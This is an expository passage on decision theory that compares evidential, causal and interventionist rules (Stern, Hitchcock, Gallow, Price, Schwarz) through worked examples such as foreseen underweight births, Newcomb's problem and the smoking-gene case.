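Suppose, using invented numbers, that the only other important cause of low birth weight is a gene that 10% of babies have. A baby with the gene has a 90% chance of being underweight whether or not its mother smokes. Without the gene, the chance is 30% if she smokes and 5% if she doesn't. Her choice is an intervention, so it is independent of the gene. The figures below are for 1,000 women who intervene to smoke and 1,000 who intervene not to.

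| | Underweight with the gene | Underweight without the gene | Share of underweight babies with the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 90 | 270 | 90/360 = 25% |
| Don't smoke | 90 | 45 | 90/135 ≈ 67% |

In each group of 1,000, exactly 100 babies have the gene, so smoking does not prevent it. But among underweight babies, smoking is strong evidence that the gene is absent. This is because birthweight is a collider, a common effect of smoking and the gene, and conditioning on it makes the two correlated.

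Suppose also that 20% of babies with the gene die, compared with 2% of the rest, and ignore the other harm that smoking does. The risk of death for an underweight baby is then

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 6.5% if she smokes

0.67 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.02 ≈ 14% if she doesn't.

EDT therefore recommends smoking if she cares enough about the baby's survival. So does Hitchcock's rule, although that rule treats her choice as an intervention. Orthodox CDT does not recommend smoking, because smoking makes no difference to whether her baby has the gene. Gallow's requirement gives the same result, since the gene is causally independent of her choice.

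The case is also awkward for Price's coin test. If coins determined which women smoked, and the oracle still reported birthweights correctly, then among the women the oracle warned, smokers' babies would have the gene less often than nonsmokers' babies. By this test, smoking is a way for the woman to ensure that her baby lacks the gene. In the original smoking gene case, Price said that a claim of that kind "would add idiocy to irrationality". He might answer that a genetic test could reveal the baby's genes before the woman chooses, so she should treat them as fixed. But then his rule about what a deliberator could find out conflicts with the coin test.

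Stern gives a second example, due to Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random tonight and break down its door if he needs to. A crystal ball shows a woman that her own door will be down in the morning. If she leaves it alone, the burglar will probably be the one who breaks it down. If she kicks it down herself, the chance that he picks her house is only 1 in 1,000. According to EDT and Hitchcock's rule, she should kick down the door if she minds burglary enough. According to orthodox CDT, she should leave it alone. Stern doesn't say which answer is right.

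### Treating the evidence as an intervention too

Stern wants a rule that agrees with CDT in such cases but still has agents maximise conditional expected utility. He proposes that the agent treat her options as interventions, as before. If she has exotic evidence, she should also condition on an intervention that brings about what she foresees, instead of on the foreseen fact itself.

In the birthweight case, she supposes that something from outside the graph makes her baby underweight. This removes the arrows into birthweight from both smoking and the gene. The gene then has a probability of 10% whether or not she smokes, and the risk of death is

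0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 3.8%

either way. She has no reason to smoke. The next table compares the rules, supposing that she would slightly rather not smoke.

| Case | EDT and Hitchcock's rule | Gallow's CDT | Stern's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen underweight birth | Smoke | Don't smoke | Don't smoke |
| Foreseen broken door | Kick it down | Leave it alone | Leave it alone |
| Foreseen survival in battle | Don't buy armour | Depends on what he expects to do | Don't buy armour |
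| Black or white coin | White | Depends on what she expects to do | White |

Stern's rule avoids the changing advice of orthodox CDT in the last two cases and the evidentialist advice in the first two. But he admits it needs a justification. The woman has learned that her baby will be underweight, but not that this will be for reasons unrelated to her choice and the baby's genes. Bayesians normally say that people should condition on what they have learned, not on something stronger.

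Stern finds a justification in Ramsey's view of choice. Ramsey wrote that any present volition of ours is "(for us) irrelevant to any past event", although other people may treat it as a sign of the past. Stern takes the underlying idea to be that a deliberator's choice must not be evidence about anything she regards as settled. Ordinarily, only past and present matters are settled for her, and treating her choice as an intervention is enough to make it irrelevant to them. When an oracle tells her about the future, part of the future is settled for her too. An intervention on her act would normally be evidence about that part, since her act may be one of its causes. Treating the foreseen event as a second intervention removes this evidential connection.

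On this view, a genuine choice must be independent both of its usual causes and of whatever the agent has evidence about. Stern can't rely on the second condition alone, because a smoker with no evidence about whether she carries the gene could satisfy it even if her act were correlated with the gene. She would then have an evidential reason to abstain.

But Ramsey's view doesn't make the stronger proposition true. Stern accepts that, for all the woman knows, her baby will be underweight because she is going to smoke, and says only that she needn't consider that possibility while she deliberates. So someone who follows his rule chooses using probabilities she doesn't believe. Stern suggests this could start a new argument against CDT, if getting CDT's verdicts means giving up ordinary conditioning. The argument would apply only to people who want to get those verdicts from EDT's rule, as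 Glymour and Meek did. Orthodox causal decision theorists get them in the birthweight and door cases by conditioning on the evidence as usual and then asking what each act would bring about.

The discarded evidence can also matter. Suppose a woman who will certainly not smoke hears the same report about her baby's weight. She can take an expensive drug that protects babies with the gene and slightly affects birthweight. Because of that effect, the oracle's report counts as exotic evidence, and Stern's rule puts the probability of the gene at 10%. She should be about 67% confident that her baby has the gene, so following the rule might lead her to refuse a drug the baby probably needs. Stern acknowledges that his rule may give counterintuitive advice when it breaks a link between the evidence and background facts that affect what the act will cause.

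Gallow objects to holding foreknowledge fixed at all when a choice could show it to be false. Suppose an agent can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle has told her she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If she holds that fixed while considering each option, taking the $1 looks as good as taking the $100. Gallow compares her to someone who concludes that he has no reason to get up because he knows he will oversleep and miss an important meeting. He does know he will miss it, but he would lose that knowledge if he got out of bed.

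Gallow makes the same criticism of a case in which Stern and Hitchcock recommend smoking. Smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle says that the agent's lungs will blacken. Stern thinks the agent may as well enjoy the cigarette. Gallow adds to the case that she is confident only smoking blackens lungs. If she then decides not to smoke, she should start to doubt the oracle, and if she smokes, she has probably given herself cancer. Followers of EDT can agree that she shouldn't smoke if they allow that the oracle may be wrong. If they are certain that the oracle is right, they have to treat the damage as unavoidable.

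Stern's method is easier to defend when nobody has seen the future. Suppose a smoker's lungs are already black and will stay that way. She consults a published statistical model that has a variable for whether a person's lungs will blacken, but none for whether they are black now. She can only approximate what she knows by setting that variable to "blackened". Her lungs are black whatever she decides today, so she would be wrong to treat their colour as a sign of whether she is about to smoke. Treating the evidence as an intervention therefore describes her situation correctly, and she doesn't need Ramsey's view of choice to justify it.

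## How an agent should model its own choices

A smoker whose lungs are already black can ignore the arrow from smoking to lung colour in her causal graph, because she knows that nothing she does today will change the colour of her lungs. To draw the arrows that lead into her own act, she has to judge whether her genes, upbringing or character are influencing the decision she is making now, and agents are seldom as sure about that.

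Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem, and the predictor is right about 99% of the people who don't intervene. Let q be her confidence that her choice is an intervention, and assume that q is the same whichever act she considers. If she is intervening, taking both boxes is better by $1,000. If she isn't, EDT's calculation applies, and taking one box is better by $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000. When she averages the two results, the advantage of taking one box is

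(1 − q) × $979,000 − q × $1,000 = $979,000 − $980,000q,

which is positive whenever q is below about 0.999. This is only an illustration, but it shows how much an interventionist two-boxer has to assume. A small doubt about whether she is intervening is enough to reverse the advice, and the predictor's success gives her a reason to doubt it.

### Why the predictor succeeds

Stern argued in 2019 that agents should sometimes be certain that they are intervening, sometimes certain that they aren't, and sometimes unsure. In Newcomb's problem, he thinks which of these is right depends on why the predictor succeeds as well as how often.

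If the predictor would be right in every possible case, nothing outside the graph can set the agent's choice, because otherwise her choice would sometimes differ from the prediction. So she can't intervene, and Stern thinks she should take one box. He says the same about a predictor who is right 95% of the time but whose errors are irreducibly random. Every choice then has a 95% chance of matching the prediction, and nothing can alter that chance. The expected value of taking one box is $950,000, and that of taking both is $51,000.

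Even when the predictor's errors have an outside cause, the agent may still be unable to intervene. In another of Stern's cases, the predictor errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent has no control over the air pressure, so she should be certain that her decision does not cause his errors.

The agent can also have good reason to be unsure whether she is intervening. Suppose ten people in every hundred temporarily have the power, without knowing it, to make a choice that nothing beforehand determines. The predictor is right about everybody else and, by luck, about half of these ten, so he is right 95% of the time overall. The agent should then be 10% confident that she is intervening. Averaging over the two possibilities now favours taking one box by 0.9 × $999,000 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $899,000.

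### What influences the decision

Stern rejects averaging as a way to extend Glymour and Meek's proposal to agents who are unsure, although it seems the natural way to do so. In his example, Moriah is thinking of dyeing her skin yellowish for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue. A weird obsession with Halloween makes children more likely to have yellowish skin and to be ostracised at school, although their skin colour doesn't cause the ostracism. Moriah knows that iron deficiency isn't influencing her decision, but she doesn't know whether she has the obsession or whether the obsession is influencing her decision.

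Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is 50% confident that her decision is an intervention, and that half of the children with yellowish skin suffer from fatigue, compared with a fifth of the others. If she averages, dyeing her skin raises her probability of fatigue by

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.15.

This gives her a reason not to use the dye, even though she is certain that her decision has nothing to do with her iron levels. The mistake comes from conditioning on yellowish skin, which is evidence of all its causes, including those that don't affect her decision.

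Stern conditions on the decision instead, and leaves open what influences it. With D(A) again standing for the decision to do A, his rule is

U(A) = Σ P(K) Σ P(O|D(A),K) u(O),

where K ranges over causal hypotheses and O over outcomes. Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, had used do(A) where this rule has D(A), so the earlier theory suits only agents who are sure that they are intervening. Some of Moriah's hypotheses now include an arrow from the obsession to her decision, and the others include no arrow into her decision at all. Since none of them has an arrow from iron deficiency to her decision, fatigue is equally likely whatever she decides. If deciding to use the dye raises the probability of ostracism by 40 percentage points on the hypotheses with the arrow, it raises it by 20 points overall, and she should take that into account.

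An agent who follows this rule needs to work out which causes of her act work through her decision. The answer can depend on which variables she includes in her causal graph. Moriah's decision is an intervention in a graph containing only iron deficiency, skin colour and fatigue, but may not be once she adds the obsession. In a complete graph of a deterministic universe, no decision would be an intervention. Ahmed's soft determinist should therefore take Bet 2 under Stern's rule, as long as her causal hypotheses give Q a chance between 0 and 1.

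### Smoking when unsure

Stern's rule has a consequence that most philosophers would reject. If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, someone who enjoys smoking may have a reason to give it up. Suppose her decision, if the gene influences it, is as strongly correlated with the gene as smoking is in the population. With the earlier utilities, deciding to smoke is better by 1 if she is intervening and worse by about 1.4 if she isn't, so under the rule she should smoke only if she is more than about 58% confident that she is intervening.

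A smoker who doesn't know whether the gene causes smoking or smoking damages the gene has the same threshold. A causal decision theorist will think this counts against Stern's rule, because abstaining might protect this smoker's genes, whereas the smoker who is unsure whether she is intervening knows that abstaining can't protect her from anything. The second smoker's only reason to abstain is that it would be good news, which is what Lewis objected to in EDT.

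Stern replies that if the smoker isn't intervening, deciding to smoke raises the objective probability of cancer, so she shouldn't ignore that possibility. He suggests that smoking still seems rational because people may assume by default that they are intervening. On that assumption, the smoker never has to think about the gene, since smoking is better for her whether or not she has it. Paul, who can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button, does have to think about whether he is a psychopath, which may lead him to notice what his decision would indicate. With the earlier figures, pressing is worth 14q − 88(1 − q) to him, where q is his confidence that he is intervening, so he should press only if q is above about 86%.

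This could explain why most philosophers would smoke but wouldn't press the button. But Joyce's treatment of the King Alfred case suggests another explanation, on which Paul should consider what his inclination to press indicates, because that affects whether pressing will kill him. Smoking doesn't cause cancer in the gene case, so the smoker has no similar reason to consider her inclinations. This explanation doesn't imply that she is wrong to ignore the gene.

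An interventionist could also object that someone who isn't intervening has no decision to make. J. L. Mackie raised a similar objection in 1977 about a case in which a psychologist predicts choices perfectly by assessing people's characters. Mackie thought that if the agent's character determines what she will do, it is pointless for her to ask what would be reasonable. Michael Dummett answered that she is still undecided between one box and two, and that knowing the psychologist has predicted her choice doesn't help her make it. Dummett thought the question would be pointless only if she expected to end up with the same boxes whatever she decided.

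Stern agrees with Dummett because the agent doesn't yet know what she will do but knows that she will do what she decides, so by deciding she can rule out one of two possibilities. He adds that even someone who disagrees should accept that an agent has a decision to make if she is highly confident, but not certain, that she is intervening. An interventionist might tell her to assume that she is intervening, arguing that nothing is at stake in her deliberation otherwise. But if that assumption is wrong, she will still leave with $1,000 instead of $1 million, so something seems to be at stake.

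### Doing without interventions

Schwarz agrees that agents can make real choices without intervening, but he doesn't want the advice to depend on whether they intervene. Even when a predictor makes mistakes, the agent may be unable to intervene. Her disposition might fully determine her choice, with all the errors coming from the predictor's imperfect evidence about that disposition. Schwarz points out that almost nobody thinks robots' choices are independent of their causes, yet robots still face decisions, and a decision theory should apply to them.

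Stern's rule conditions on the agent's decision instead of on whatever happens to move her, which deals with Schwarz's other objection, about random muscle twitches that count as interventions. But when her disposition determines her decision, she would take one box under this rule, which is not the result Schwarz wants.

Schwarz's own proposal was to do without interventions by using separate causal hypotheses for a full box and an empty one. After talking to Stern, Schwarz came to doubt that causal models allow this (*IDT again*). They normally have to satisfy a "Minimality Condition", under which an arrow shouldn't be in the graph if the graph would still satisfy the Causal Markov Condition without it.

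If the opaque box is certainly empty, its contents aren't correlated with anything. The arrow from the prediction to the contents then represents no correlation, even though the predictor did decide what to put in the box. Schwarz considers keeping the arrow by saying that the contents still depend non-trivially on the prediction, even though they have probability 1. But then taking one box makes it more likely that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, and so makes the million more likely, which restores the correlation he wanted to remove.

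He could block it by letting the prediction raise the probability of the choice without letting the choice raise the probability of the prediction. Ordinary probabilities don't allow this, because if one event raises the probability of another, the second also raises the probability of the first. Schwarz thinks such one-way probabilities might be reasonable, but says that anyone who used them would be building causation into the probabilities, so it would be no surprise that the resulting theory was causal.

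If the agent knows how accurate the predictor is, an orthodox causal model therefore seems to leave her with a single hypothesis, on which the contents of the box are uncertain and correlated with her choice. She should also be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides, so she can hardly regard her decision as coming from outside the graph. Schwarz concludes that even Stern's 2017 theory, which he had hoped to simplify, would then recommend acting on a merely evidential correlation. This is a problem for using causal models as dependency hypotheses, but not for Lewis, whose hypotheses don't have to satisfy the Minimality Condition.

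### Representing options as uncaused

An agent might have a good reason to treat her choices as interventions even if they aren't. Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency* starts from the observation that people evaluate options by what would follow from them, not by what would have led to them. Suppose Jack can go to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody would recommend it to him for that reason. An evidentialist can explain this too, because Jack already knows how much money he has, so hiring the limousine would give him no reason to think he was rich.

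In a harder case, a woman called Jocasta is confident that the universe obeys certain deterministic laws. Someone asks her whether it does, and she wants only to tell the truth, so she should obviously say yes. On Lewis's method, however, if she had said no, a small miracle would have broken the laws and her answer would have been true.

| | The laws hold | The laws don't hold |
|---|---|---|
| She says yes | True | False |
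| If she had said no instead | True, because of the miracle | Almost certainly true |

If Jocasta has even a slight doubt about the laws, Lewis's method therefore favours saying no. Cian Dorr would keep the laws and suppose the past had been different. His method gives the right answer here, but a similar problem arises if the question is about a past event that, on his view, would have been different. Jocasta seems to need to hold both the laws and the past fixed while she varies her answer, and she can't do that consistently if the laws are deterministic.

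Schwarz explains why agents might think this way by imagining how he would design a robot. The robot chooses among basic "motor commands", and its database records what tends to follow each one. For example, one command usually raises the robot's left arm, but presses the arm against the wall if a wall is in the way. The commands don't describe any real event, not even the electrical signals they set off, so in the robot's beliefs they are logically independent of everything else. Schwarz suggests that the database should contain nothing about what leads to a command. Otherwise the robot might choose a command because it preferred the past associated with it, even though it has no influence over the past. He suspects that evolution designed human beings in roughly the same way.

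On this account, people represent their options as interventions even though their choices have ordinary causes. Schwarz calls this picture of agency a fiction, but he doubts that any alternative is both accurate and workable, and says that perhaps the best we can do is "to play along". He also warns that cases like Jocasta's may continue to puzzle us.

Schwarz explains well why choices seem to come from outside the causal order, but as an argument for two-boxing, his explanation assumes too much. It leaves out the causes of choices because agents can't influence the past. An evidentialist agrees that they can't influence it, but thinks that what a choice indicates about the past can still matter. An agent built on Schwarz's plan would presumably take Ahmed's Bet 1 and lose a dollar, since she would give Q the same probability whichever way she considered moving her hand.

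The advantages of habitually treating every choice as an intervention also depend on what the agent is likely to face. Stern notes that someone who is going to meet a perfect predictor could win the million by making sure beforehand that she will take one box. Even a causal decision theorist should advise her to shape her character this way if she can do so before the predictor examines it. If she had a fixed habit of treating every choice as an intervention, she would get only $1,000.

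### Comparing the verdicts

The table applies four theories to cases from earlier sections. The interventionist in the last column is certain that she is intervening. The woman in the birthweight case slightly prefers not to smoke but cares much more about her baby's survival.

| Case | Plain EDT | Lewis's CDT | Price | Interventionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking gene | Don't smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
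| Predictor who reads dispositions | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes, by the coin test | Both boxes |
| True seer | One box | Both boxes | One box | One box, if the choice affects the prediction |
| Foreseen underweight birth | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke, by the coin test | Depends on how she treats the oracle's report |

In the smoking gene case, plain EDT keeps the arrow from the gene to smoking and uses the general cancer rates. The interventionist removes that arrow. Lewis can keep it because he weights hypotheses about the smoker's genes by their unconditional probabilities. Price ignores the correlation because it would disappear if a coin decided who smoked.

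The same assumptions divide the theories over a predictor who reads dispositions, but the interventionist's assumption is harder to defend here. A smoker may have no idea whether her genes affect decisions like hers, but someone facing a predictor with a long record of success has strong evidence that people's dispositions affect their decisions. An agent who followed Stern's 2019 rule would probably take one box in this case. Price's advice is also less secure here, because he and Liu asked in 2018 what would happen to people who adopted a policy, and that question seems to favour one-boxing.

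A predictor who is a true seer would still be right if the agent's choice were an intervention. Nothing else in the graph causes an intervention, so under the Causal Markov Condition it can be correlated with the prediction only if it helps to cause the prediction. An interventionist who trusts the seer's record therefore has to draw an arrow from her choice to the prediction. Removing the arrows into her choice leaves that arrow in place, so she takes one box, as Price does. Hitchcock can reach the same verdict if the agent is certain that the seer is right and conditions on that after supposing that she intervenes.

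An interventionist who insists that causes can't come after their effects has to say either that the axiom doesn't hold when there are seers, or that the seer would fail if people really intervened, in which case he isn't the kind of seer that Price described. Lewis's CDT recommends taking both boxes if we hold the past fixed when we judge what would have happened, since the prediction then stays the same whatever the agent does.

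In the birthweight case, the theories can agree that nothing in the graph influences the woman's decision, but they disagree about the arrows into her baby's weight. Plain EDT and Hitchcock's rule keep the arrows from smoking and from the gene, while Stern removes both. Lewis can keep both by letting the oracle's report change her confidence that the baby has the gene, and then ignoring any further evidence about the gene that smoking would provide.

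Price's coin test favours smoking here, but his rule about what a deliberator could find out before choosing does not. He therefore needs to say which takes priority, and knowing what caused the woman's decision wouldn't help him do so.
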